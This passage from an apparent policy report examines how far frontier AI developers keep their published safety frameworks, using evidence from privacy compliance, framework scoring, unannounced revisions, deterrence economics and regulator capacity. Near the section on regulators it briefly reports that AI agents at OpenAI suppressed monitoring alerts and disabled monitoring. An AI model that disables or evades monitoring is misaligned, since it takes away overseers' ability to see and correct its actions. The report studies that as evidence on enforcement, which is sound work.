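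The researchers also checked 500 websites by hand. The software had flagged 54 of them for ignoring a refusal, and 49 of those flags were correct. Some sites claim a "legitimate interest" in tracking people who refuse, but only 16.2% of the sites that ignored refusals relied on that argument, and a taskforce of European regulators has rejected it.

The complexity of the law can't explain much of this, because a site owner doesn't need a lawyer to understand that "reject" means no. But websites are complicated, and an owner may not know what another company's advertising code does. Bouhoula and colleagues blame a mixture of ignorance and malice.

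The most popular sites looked better and behaved worse:

| Popularity within a country | No cookie notice | No reject button | Ignored a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 24.4% | 54.6% | 70.1% |
| Top 10,000 | 34.4% | 57.6% | 64.2% |
| Top 100,000 | 49.2% | 63.8% | 56.1% |
| Top 500,000 | 55.8% | 63.8% | 57.2% |

Popular sites probably have better lawyers, attract more attention from regulators, and have more to lose if they stop tracking people. This is worrying for frontier AI. The tax studies suggested that large, expert organisations make fewer honest mistakes, but the sites with the most resources seem to have used them to comply with the visible part of the law.

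An inspector's findings also depend a great deal on whether they check a company's records or its behaviour. Matte and colleagues looked at how sites using a common industry standard for consent recorded visitors' choices, and found that 5% ignored refusals. Bouhoula and colleagues later looked at the cookies on sites using the same standard, and found that 81.9% ignored refusals. The two studies covered different sites in different years, but Bouhoula and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to the difference in method. An auditor who read only the records would have concluded that nearly every site respected refusals.

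### California's opt-out signal

When a Californian's browser sends a signal called the Global Privacy Control, businesses covered by the state's privacy law must stop selling or sharing that person's data. In *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent the signal to 11,708 sites. Only about a third of the sites that seemed to sell or share data used any of four standard codes for recording a visitor's choice. Of that third, 44% recorded the opt-out correctly in every code they used in December 2023, 43% in February 2024 and 45% in April 2024.

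Those codes are records, so actual tracking could be worse. In a 2026 audit, the privacy firm webXray checked cookies instead, visiting more than 7,000 popular sites with the signal switched on. According to CalMatters (2026), the firm found that Google kept tracking users in 86% of cases, Meta in 69% and Microsoft in 50%. It also found that some compliance tools sold to businesses often ignored the signal, one of them more than 90% of the time.

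Google replied that webXray had misunderstood its products. Microsoft said it does stop sharing data for personalised advertising, but needs some cookies for other purposes. A cookie alone can't settle the dispute, because California restricts the sale and sharing of data, and an outsider can't see what Microsoft does with the data afterwards. Meta will find it harder to use the same defence, since webXray says Meta's tracking code never checks for the signal.

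Privacy law has changed some conduct as well as producing paperwork. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* describes a study in which researchers loaded the same 525 popular websites from several countries. Visitors in Germany and Spain encountered 50.5% fewer connections to trackers than visitors elsewhere. Most of the reduction came in places where regulators bring cases.

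### Scoring what AI companies promise

The first attempts to hold AI companies to their published promises dealt with voluntary commitments. In 2023 the White House persuaded leading companies to accept eight, on subjects such as safety testing and the security of model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. On average the companies earned about half the available points. They did worst on the security of model weights, where most scored zero.

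Some companies that scored zero on weight security may still have protected their weights well and kept quiet about it, since a detailed description could help a thief. The White House had asked companies to take certain actions, but Wang and colleagues could score only what the companies disclosed.

Safety frameworks have since become the main way companies make safety promises. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A framework that combined the best practices across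 the 12 would have scored 54%.

The scores are useful mainly for showing where the frameworks are weak. A low score doesn't mean that a company broke the law, because the benchmark is deliberately demanding. Companies often wrote that they "may" take an important step, or would do so "as appropriate". Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept in terms an outsider could verify, and a company can hardly break its promise not to take unacceptable risks if it never defines them.

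Scoring documents also rewards companies that write good documents. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do beyond their frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether companies keep their promises. They regard Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as leading in model capabilities. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside this group, perhaps because those companies face less pressure to carry out what they write. One of them, G42, came third overall, and Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organisation had helped to write its framework.

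### Changes that developers do not announce

A company can also escape a promise by rewriting it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks and compared 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies. Zhu checked whether the meaning of each commitment had materially changed, for instance because "will" had become "may" or a threshold had moved, and, if so, whether a reader of the company's changelog or announcement would have learned of the change.

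xAI published no account of its four revisions. The other eight contained 392 material changes. The companies never mentioned 118 of them, and for another 134 they named only the general subject without identifying what had changed. That gives two rates of unannounced change:

Strict: (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

Lenient: 118 / 392 = 30%

A change by Google DeepMind shows why the difference between the strict and lenient rates matters. It had set one danger threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version removed the number and compared progress only with "historical rates". Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, so readers would have known that the definitions had changed but would probably not have guessed that this one had become vaguer. Only the strict rate counts this change as unannounced.

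In its first framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The second made outside evaluation discretionary, and none of the 12 items in its changelog mentioned this. Longer accounts of changes didn't seem to help much. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 revision was more than 14,000 words long and still left 67% of the material changes unidentified on the strict measure.

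Zhu also found that 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure excludes 173 new commitments, so on its own it makes the record look more one-sided than it was. If the new commitments count as improvements, about 250 changes strengthened the frameworks and 230 weakened them. These totals don't show whether the frameworks improved overall, because a new commitment may be worth much less than the one it replaces.

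Companies seemed more willing to announce changes that strengthened a commitment than changes that weakened one. On the strict measure, they failed to identify 52% of the strengthening changes and 70% of the weakening ones. On the lenient measure, the rates were close, at 30% and 33%. So companies usually pointed to the right subject in both cases, but they were vaguer about what they had weakened.

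The study's main weakness is that language models did much of the coding. Anthropic's Claude made the first pass, and Zhu then ruled on the doubtful cases and spot-checked the rest. Other Claude models coded a sample and agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material. Agreement on whether a company had announced a change was much lower, below the usual minimum even for tentative conclusions. Zhu was the only human coder, and Anthropic is one of the companies in the study.

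When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. It therefore seems safe to say that companies fail to spell out most of their changes, but it is much less certain how many they leave out entirely.

California's law requires a developer to justify a material change to its safety framework, but the developer can give a general reason without listing every promise it altered. The European Code asks for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, but a company could also satisfy this in general terms. For most of its revisions, though not the largest, Anthropic has gone further by publishing a redline, a copy with every edit marked. Zhu examined one redline and found that it showed all five material changes, while the written summaries missed two.

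### What publication still makes possible

Zhu could count the changes only because the companies had published the old and new versions. Publication lets outsiders compare a promise with other public information, and they have found several apparent breaches that way. In 2025 xAI promised to share its evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a safety report. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began when critics compared OpenAI's framework with the company's report on the model.

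xAI's latest revision may be another case. Zhu counted 44 material changes in the framework that xAI published in June 2026, including 24 that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and found no published explanation. California's law had by then required a justification for nearly six months. xAI may have published one that Zhu missed, or it may argue that the changes weren't material to the framework as a whole. But anyone can now ask the question, which would have been impossible if the framework had been a private document.

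All three of these cases came to light because something was missing from the public record or didn't match it. Outsiders are much less likely to notice when a company publishes everything it promised but ran the tests it describes badly or not at all.

Weakening a promise may also improve it in some cases. The early frameworks contained guesses about models that didn't exist yet, and a company that never revised them would be following rules it knew to be wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development unilaterally and explained why at length. Meta changed the consequence of a "high" risk rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and listed the change in its changelog. Critics who dislike these decisions can dispute the reasons for them.

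A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final framework, published the following month, no longer contained them. xAI may have dropped the thresholds because they were poorly chosen, but the timing makes that harder to believe, and the company gave no public reason.

### Whether binding promises makes companies promise less

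Because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, a careful lawyer would advise the company to promise less. The most direct evidence that this happens comes from Microsoft, which in February 2026 changed its framework reviews from every six months to at least every twelve. The changelog gives the reason as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". California requires an annual review, so Microsoft seems to have treated the legal minimum as a reason to do less than it had promised.

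xAI made a similar change to a more important promise. Its December 2025 framework set a limit on how often a model could give dishonest answers in a test called MASK. The June 2026 version replaced that limit with a general commitment to apply "systemic risk acceptance criteria", using the EU's term for the dangers its law covers. Anyone could have checked the old promise by running the test.

Anthropic has split its promises between two documents. In December 2025, less than two weeks before California's law took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the older policy because it was more comprehensive. If California's law covers only the compliance framework, Anthropic could argue that breaking a promise found only in the scaling policy does not violate the law.

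The split also makes changes harder to judge. Anthropic's older policy described plans for security audits in some detail, including independent checks of its risk assessments. Those commitments moved to the compliance document, where Anthropic states more briefly that it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Zhu counts such moves as weakening, but the newer commitments may be worth more despite being vaguer, because the state can enforce them and could not enforce the old ones.

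The compliance document goes beyond California's law in one respect, because Anthropic promises to publish a changelog as well as a justification. However, Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions from its website, so readers can't check the changelog against the old text.

These examples show that some companies have trimmed their promises to fit the law. They don't show that the law has made promises weaker overall. The share of changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them was 78% in revisions before 2026 and 72% afterwards. The companies also differed widely in 2026:

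| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Microsoft, February | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Meta, April | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind, April | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| xAI, June | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Naver, July | 11 | 4 | 9 |

Naver, a South Korean company that California's law probably doesn't cover, weakened its existing commitments about as often as the average. Competition, or models getting close to the old thresholds, could have led companies to loosen their promises even without the law. Developers may also have cut promises in 2025 because they expected the law, which would make the comparison between the two periods misleading.

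A better test would track only promises that an outsider could prove a company had broken, such as a numerical threshold or a fixed date for a review. If the law discourages promises, these should disappear faster from the frameworks of companies that California can fine than from those of companies it can't, and faster from compliance documents than from voluntary policies at the same company. With so few developers, even a clear difference would be only suggestive.

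Researchers would also need to know whether developers still do what each deleted promise described, which the published frameworks don't show. Microsoft may still review its framework every six months, in which case the public has lost a way to hold it to account but no safety work has been lost. If the reviews have become less frequent, the law may have made Microsoft's practice slightly worse.

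## How the chance of detection and the size of the penalty affect compliance

A lawyer who advises a developer to promise less assumes that breaking a promise could harm the company. The harm depends on how likely the authorities are to discover the violation and what they do about it. The maximum fines under the American state laws are tiny compared with a large developer's revenue, so on their own they can deter only violations that save the company very little.

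### The basic model of deterrence

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker described criminals as weighing expected gains against expected punishment, and in 1972 Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the idea to tax evasion. Di Bartolomeo, Fedeli and Papa explain in *Nudging tax compliance* (2026) that the taxpayer in this model treats evasion as a gamble with known odds of being caught and a known penalty.

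For a company deciding whether to obey a rule, let C be the cost of complying, p the probability that an authority detects a violation, and F the sanction that follows. A company that complies pays C. One that breaks the rule pays F with probability p and otherwise pays nothing, so its expected penalty is:

p × F + (1 − p) × 0 = p × F

If the company cares only about money, it complies when complying costs less than the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. For example, if complying costs $2 million and the fine is $10 million, it complies when the chance of detection is above 20%.

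Detection may be fairly unlikely even for serious misconduct. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) cites an estimate that only a third of frauds by large listed companies are ever detected. To deter a company at that rate, a fine has to be more than three times what the company saves by breaking the rule.

Doubling the fine deters exactly as much as doubling the chance of detection in this model. A large fine costs the state little more to impose than a small one, but inspectors need salaries, so the cheapest policy in this model seems to be huge fines and few inspections. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and an AI catastrophe could easily do more damage than the developer could pay for. Admati and colleagues also note that authorities may hold back from fines that would hurt innocent people.

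It is also unclear whether people respond equally to the chance of detection and the size of the penalty. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental enforcement, reports that some field research finds the probability of punishment matters more than its severity, while laboratory experiments find the opposite.

The model leaves out other reasons to comply. A company that breaks a rule can lose customers, staff or a licence, or face a private lawsuit, and some people obey rules because they think they should. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues tested for this sense of duty with 192 participants, who had to declare income and pay tax on it. Anyone who hid income and was audited paid the missing tax plus a penalty of 66%. For each token of tax owed, a participant who hid the income therefore paid nothing without an audit and 1.66 tokens with one. Someone who cared only about average earnings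 should have cheated whenever the chance of an audit was below 1 ÷ 1.66, or about 60%.

In some rounds, everyone knew that the chance of detection was 50%, and a random half of the participants received a reminder that told them nothing new. The reminder made them about 16 percentage points less likely to cheat, although those who still cheated hid just as much. The stakes were small, and a reminder may have less effect on a company deciding about a product launch.

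### A worked example for a frontier developer

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises thorough outside testing before each major release, and keeping that promise for one model would cost $50 million. Most of that could come from delaying the release rather than from testers' fees. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's report on its securities filing. A company of that size would lose about $50 million if a four-week delay reduced its revenue in those weeks by 1%.

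California can fine the developer at most $1 million for a violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in that quarter. Even if the state were certain to detect the violation and impose the maximum fine, the developer would save $49 million by skipping the tests, so more inspections can't solve this problem.

In the EU, the maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in annual turnover is 3% of turnover, or $600 million. The fine therefore deters once the chance of detection exceeds 50 ÷ 600, or about 8%.

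That calculation assumes the maximum fine. If the company expects to pay a tenth of the maximum, the necessary chance of detection rises to 83%. The calculation also assumes prompt payment, but the American power plant settlements took seven years on average. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $600 million paid in seven years is worth about $308 million today, so the chance of detection has to exceed 16%.

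This table shows the lowest chance of detection at which each penalty would deter a company that cares only about money:

| Penalty the company expects | Complying costs $0.5m | Complying costs $5m | Complying costs $50m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m (California, one violation) | 50% | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| $3m (New York or Illinois, one later violation) | 17% | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
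| $60m (EU, a tenth of the maximum) | 0.8% | 8% | 83% |
| $600m (EU, the maximum) | 0.1% | 0.8% | 8% |

The state fines can be enough to make companies carry out cheap duties such as posting a framework online, which costs far less than $1 million. A company that responded only to the fines would publish the framework and skip the tests.

### Counting violations

A court could raise the total penalty by finding several violations in the same conduct. In *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, the privacy lawyer Haley Fine lists breaking a framework and misrepresenting compliance with it as separate violations. A developer that skips the tests in its framework and then says it followed the framework has arguably committed both and could owe $2 million.

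Even if detection were certain, a court would have to find more than 50 violations and impose the maximum fine for each to make skipping the tests unprofitable in the $50 million example. If the chance of detection were 25%, it would have to find more than 200. The court might reach these totals by counting each missed test, or each day the untested model stayed on the market, as a separate violation, but a developer would probably argue that it made one decision and broke one promise.

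How violations are counted also affects what a company does after it breaks a rule. A developer that has released an untested model can limit its fine by withdrawing the model if each day counts as a separate violation, but not if the whole episode counts as one. But daily counting could also create an enormous liability for filing a form late, and a cautious company might respond by promising even less.

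An order to take a model off the market could frighten a developer more than a fine. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so if most of its sales depended on one model, a day's suspension would cost nearly as much as the tests. But the European AI Office treats its power to withdraw a model as a fallback, so developers may think a withdrawal very unlikely.

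### What happens when people expect detection

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment that Denmark's tax authority ran on 42,784 people. In 2007 it thoroughly audited a random half of them without warning and did not audit the rest, however suspicious their returns looked. The auditors found an evasion rate of about 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported, but just 0.3% for income that an employer, bank or other third party also reported. The version published in 2011 reports the same contrast. Both rates are minimums, because even a thorough audit misses some hidden income.

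In an ordinary year the tax authority audits only 4.2% of individual returns, and it rarely imposes fines because it can't easily tell fraud from honest mistakes. Overall evasion was still only about 1.8% of income, although the basic model would predict widespread cheating from those facts. Evasion was low because third parties reported 95% of income and a computer compares every return with their reports, so the authority will almost certainly notice missing wages.

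The audit rate was therefore a poor guide to the chance of detection, which depended much more on the kind of income. The inspection rate is likely to be a poor guide for frontier developers too, since officials could inspect a developer every year and still not learn that its staff had cut a test short.

In 2008 the Danish tax authority sent letters to random groups of employees before the filing deadline. It told one group that all of them would be audited and another that half of them would be. People who received a letter were more likely to revise their reported income upwards, and the threat of a certain audit had the larger effect. Being audited the previous year also made people report more. Both increases came from self-reported income. Income reported by third parties didn't change, presumably because people were hiding almost none of it.

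In an earlier experiment, in 1995, the US state of Minnesota told 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers that it would closely examine the returns they were about to file. *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian, 2001) reports that people on low and middle incomes paid more tax than a comparison group, especially if they had business or farm income, which was easier to hide. Surprisingly, high earners reported owing less than the comparison group.

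In their 1998 working paper, *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod suggest that high earners saw the audit as a negotiation. A taxpayer with a good accountant might claim every doubtful deduction, expecting the auditor to reject some and accept others. The drop among high earners may be a fluke, since Kleven and colleagues describe it as statistically insignificant, although a later study of corporate audits describes it as significant. If the negotiation explanation is right, the threat of an audit works worst on people with expert advisers, which every large frontier developer has.

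### Large companies that know an audit is coming

Studies of big companies' taxes probably offer the closest comparison to frontier AI. Hoopes, Mescall and Pittman (2012) found that listed American companies avoid less tax when audits are more likely. They estimated that raising the chance of an audit from 19% to 37% increases the share of profit a company pays in tax by nearly two percentage points, or about 7% of what it was paying.

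That suggests a modest effect. *Tax Reporting Behavior Under Audit Certainty* (Ayers, Seidman and Towery, 2019) found that the effect may not continue as the chance of an audit approaches certainty. The paper studied a federal programme that audits some of the largest and most complex American companies every year. A team of tax officials and industry specialists spends much of the year at each company's main offices.

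Ayers and colleagues followed 405 companies that first entered the programme between 2000 and 2011 and compared them with similar companies whose status didn't change. The new entrants didn't pay significantly more tax when they filed, but they set aside more money in case they later owed more. Companies in the programme also paid larger settlements. The audits seem to have raised money mainly because auditors found problems, rather than because companies complied better beforehand.

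The comparison companies also faced a risk of audit, so the study doesn't show that companies would pay the same tax if nobody checked. Even in the programme, officials couldn't examine every transaction, so a company that was certain of an audit could still think a particular tax trick would probably get through it.

These results suggest that if a state inspected every large frontier developer each year, the certainty of inspection might not change compliance much by itself. Developers would care more about whether the inspectors could find a skipped test and what would happen if they did.

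Companies can also get better at handling audits. *Tax Audits and Accounting Labor Investment*, a conference paper, reports that companies respond to audits by hiring more in-house accountants, and that this offsets the rise in tax that audits cause. These accountants may correct errors as well as defend doubtful claims. An AI developer could similarly respond to inspections by hiring people to deal with inspectors.

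A weak audit may even reduce later compliance, because someone who sees an auditor miss a problem learns that the chance of detection is low. In a laboratory experiment by Kasper and Alm (*Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*), people became more honest after an audit that uncovered most of their hidden income, but less honest after one that missed most of it. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) reports that face-to-face audits generally improve taxpayers' later compliance, whereas audits by mail sometimes reduce it.

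### How one fine affects other companies

Fining one company can deter others. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills that had to report their water pollution every month. After a regulator fined one mill, the statewide probability of a violation fell by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, apparently because they had learned that the regulator was willing to impose fines. Much of the effect had faded by the second year.

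Whether regulators imposed a fine mattered much more than its size. A 10% larger fine reduced violations by only about 1% more. Formal orders and notices of noncompliance without a fine had no detectable effect.

The two-thirds drop was small in absolute terms, because only about 2% of mills broke their limits in an average month. The mills also measured their own pollution, so a fine might have led them to hide violations rather than prevent them. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more pollution when an inspector was present and found no significant difference. But inspectors had to discuss their plans with managers beforehand, so a mill could have cut its pollution just for the visit, which the study couldn't have detected.

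There are only a handful of large frontier developers, so all of them would hear about the first fine. They would learn that a state was prepared to act, and might change their behaviour even if the sum was trivial. But a developer that fully understood the law would also know that the most it could be fined was $1 million per violation. The paper mills' response suggests that a fine can deter by changing what companies believe, but it doesn't show that a fine can deter when the maximum is a fiftieth of what a company saves by breaking the law.

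### Why companies comply when fines are rare

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why American companies obeyed pollution rules much of the time when they seemed to have little reason to. According to Heyes and Rickman's *Regulatory dealing*, the EPA rarely pursued the violations it found, and the penalties it did impose were small compared with the cost of complying.

Harrington's answer was that companies deal with the same regulator repeatedly. The regulator can treat a first offence leniently, then watch the company closely and punish any further offence heavily until the company has complied for some time. A closely watched company gains more from complying than the fine it avoids, because good behaviour returns it to the lenient group. The regulator therefore gets more compliance from the same small budget.

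Heyes and Rickman offer another explanation, in which the regulator overlooks violations in some areas in return for better compliance in others. This approach could suit an AI regulator that constantly deals with the same few companies, but outsiders would find it hard to tell apart from favouritism.

The puzzle may also be smaller than it looks. In *A dissolving paradox*, Nyborg and Telle (2004) found that Norwegian regulators rarely punished minor violations, which were common. Serious violations were rarer, and companies that committed them faced a credible threat of harsh punishment. This is roughly what the basic model predicts. An average fine across all violations can make enforcement look weak even when companies have good reason to fear punishment for serious ones.

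Harrington's puzzle concerns companies that had to report on themselves, which matters for frontier developers. *Truth or Consequences?* (Livernois and McKenna, 1996) shows in a theoretical model that, under self-reporting, a lower fine for breaking the rules can produce more compliance. If the fine for an admitted violation is low and the punishment for concealing one is heavier, more companies will admit violations, and the regulator can order them to fix the problem.

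The state AI laws create no such difference between their maximum fines. Suppose a developer must report an incident, and the report would reveal that it broke its framework. If it reports the incident, it risks a $1 million fine for breaking the framework. If it stays silent and the state finds out, it could owe another $1 million for not reporting. Assuming the state always imposes the maximum, silence costs less on average if the chance of detection is below 50%. California can set a lower fine for a less severe violation, so it could be lenient with developers that report their own violations, but they would have to trust it to do so.

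### Penalties that rise for repeat offenders

The EPA uses something like Harrington's approach for air pollution. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes a Texas oil refinery that leaked benzene, apparently because a worker or contractor closed a valve that should have stayed open. The EPA then classed the refinery as a "high priority violator". The next year a minor release, similar to earlier ones, brought a fine twice as large as usual. The extra scrutiny continued until the refinery had made two investments in pollution control.

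Blundell and colleagues used records on American industrial plants from 2007 to 2013 to estimate how much plants would pay to avoid each kind of treatment by regulators. They estimated that, for the average plant, being classed as a high priority violator was equivalent to a fine of $10,900 every quarter, on top of any actual fines. They suggest that the label may damage a plant's reputation and its relations with neighbours.

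Blundell and colleagues then simulated what would happen if the EPA treated all violators alike. In the version of the paper published in 2020, pollution damage rose by 164% if total fines stayed the same. To keep damage at its actual level, the EPA would have had to collect 519% more in fines. These results come from a model of how plants plan ahead, and nobody has tried treating all violators alike in practice. The working paper also found that making penalties rise more steeply than they already did would have changed little.

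New York and Illinois have adopted a simple form of escalation by tripling the maximum fine after a first violation. A $3 million fine still can't deter a company that would save $50 million by breaking the rules. More importantly, escalation requires the regulator to tolerate some early violations. That is reasonable when a first offence releases a small amount of benzene, but a frontier developer's first serious violation could cause a catastrophe. A developer may also release only a few major models before the technology or the law changes, so the threat of a harsher penalty next time deters it less.

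### Costs beyond the fine

Even a large fine may not deter the people who decide whether to break the rule. In a theoretical model by Admati and colleagues, shareholders set the manager's pay to maximize the company's profit after fines. If misconduct remains profitable, raising the fine may achieve little, because the company can adjust the manager's pay to restore the incentive to break the rule. Fining the manager personally can also fail, because the company can offer more shares or insure the manager against the loss.

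A frontier developer could lead staff to skip tests without ordering them to, by paying large bonuses for releasing AI models on time. Not every developer wants profit at any cost, but the theoretical model shows why a regulator might want to know how a company pays its managers as well as what it promises in its safety framework.

Admati and colleagues also find that penalty discounts for companies that report themselves or run compliance programmes can increase total harm, because they reduce the expected penalty for misconduct. This conflicts with the case for leniency towards companies that report honestly, but both can be right, depending on what the company stands to gain. A small discount may encourage a developer to admit an accident, but a guarantee of leniency could encourage it to take a profitable risk and confess later.

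A company may comply even when the fine alone gives it no reason to. If R is what it would lose in business, lawsuits and staff after a violation became public, it complies when C < p × (F + R). If compliance costs $50 million (C), the fine is $1 million (F) and the chance of exposure is one in four (p), R has to exceed $199 million. That is little more than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A bank or hospital that stopped trusting a developer's safety claims might take its business elsewhere, and losing a few large customers could account for much of that sum.

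But R is hard to predict, and it depends on whether customers care. They may not leave over a skipped test that harmed nobody, especially if the model is better than its competitors.

Some employees will know if the company skips a safety test, even if no regulator detects it. They may refuse to go along with it, resign or tell the authorities. A developer that needs scarce researchers has a reason to keep its promises to them even when nobody outside is checking, provided those researchers care about safety and would leave if it broke them.

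## What regulators need in order to enforce, and what they have done so far

A developer thinking about skipping a safety test has to guess how likely its regulator is to find out and act. That depends on the regulator's staff, information, legal powers and willingness to take on a powerful company, and complex rules strain all four.

### How complex rules use up a regulator's capacity

A violation leads to a penalty only if an authority looks in the right place, recognises what it finds as a violation, and then pursues it. The chance of detection and pursuit is therefore:

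p = chance of looking × chance of recognising × chance of pursuing

If each step has an 80% chance of following from the one before, p is 51%. If a vaguer rule cuts each chance by a quarter, to 60%, p falls to 22%, which more than halves the company's risk.

A vague rule can take up a lot of staff time. In the EPA's cases against power plants, settlements took seven years on average. Vague wording can also make regulators reluctant to enforce a rule. British accounting regulators, for example, hesitated to use their broad principle because they feared losing in court.

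Regulators of frontier AI also face a shortage of experts, because anyone who can judge a developer's safety tests could probably get a job running them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, notes that one of its contributors has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI.

Even a well-staffed regulator can't obtain information that the developer doesn't have. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face, days after the attack began. In October, OpenAI reported that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are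 testing (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

### Why more inspections may achieve little

In the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018) worked with the pollution regulator to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random instead of sending inspectors where it expected violations, and compliance rose only slightly.

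The inspectors had already been using their judgement to find the worst polluters. The researchers estimated that half of the factories normally received less than one visit a year, while those inspectors expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators. In a model based on the experiment, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones.

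This supports giving inspectors discretion, provided they have good information and use it honestly. The Gujarat regulator had long experience of local factories. AI regulators have been doing the job for only months, so their suspicions may be much less accurate.

A regulator can monitor every large frontier developer because there are so few, but choosing which model, promise or incident to examine closely is harder. A sensible regulator would mostly investigate what looks suspicious but also check some promises at random, because targeted inspections can't show how often developers break promises nobody suspects them of breaking. Denmark's tax authority could measure evasion because it audited people at random.

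### What happens when money or resolve runs short

Budget cuts can weaken the supervision of large companies, as they did at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2020 that the agency's funding had fallen by 20% since 2010, adjusted for inflation, and that its enforcement staff and funding had fallen by about 30%. Between 2010 and 2018, the share of corporate tax returns it audited fell by 37%. The IRS used to audit nearly every company with more than $20 billion in assets, but by 2018 it audited only about half.

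An audit of a huge company takes experienced staff a long time, whereas the agency can check a simple personal return by post. So when experienced staff leave, the most complicated cases suffer first. These figures measure the agency's effort, not how companies responded. But Hoopes and colleagues found that companies avoid less tax when audits are more likely, so the cuts probably led large companies to avoid somewhat more.

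European privacy regulators can impose large fines but rarely do. The campaign group noyb, which files many complaints itself and wants tougher enforcement, used official figures to calculate that only 1.3% of cases before the EU's data protection authorities from 2018 to 2023 ended in a fine. A company that read this figure would not expect a fine, though it doesn't mean that nearly 99% of violators escaped, because some of the other cases were presumably unfounded and authorities settled others or ended them with an order.

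### Who enforces the frontier AI laws

| Authority | Main role | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | Can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, impose fines and withdraw models | Has sent formal questions to developers; no announced fine |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk | Must publish its first yearly summary from January 2027 |
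| California attorney general | Can sue for penalties under SB 53 and enforce the state's general laws | Has sued OpenAI |
| New York's new office and attorney general | The office runs the scheme and can write rules; the attorney general can seek penalties | Law takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois emergency management agency and attorney general | Receive incident reports; the attorney general can seek penalties | Law takes effect in January 2027, audits a year later |

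The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The unit is tiny compared with companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but it also has few companies to supervise. If its staff were divided evenly among the 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, there would be three people for each. Three good people could read everything a developer publishes and ask hard questions about it, but they could hardly rerun its safety tests each time it released a model.

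In California, incident reports go to the state's emergency services agency, which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. The agency's yearly summary will contain only anonymised, combined information about incidents, as ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* explains, and the attorney general will publish a similar summary of whistleblower reports. Outsiders will therefore have some idea of how many reports arrived, but probably won't be able to tell which developers sent none.

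New York and Illinois will charge developers fees, which may protect the states' regulators from the kind of cuts that weakened the US tax agency, although legislators could still limit what the regulators spend.

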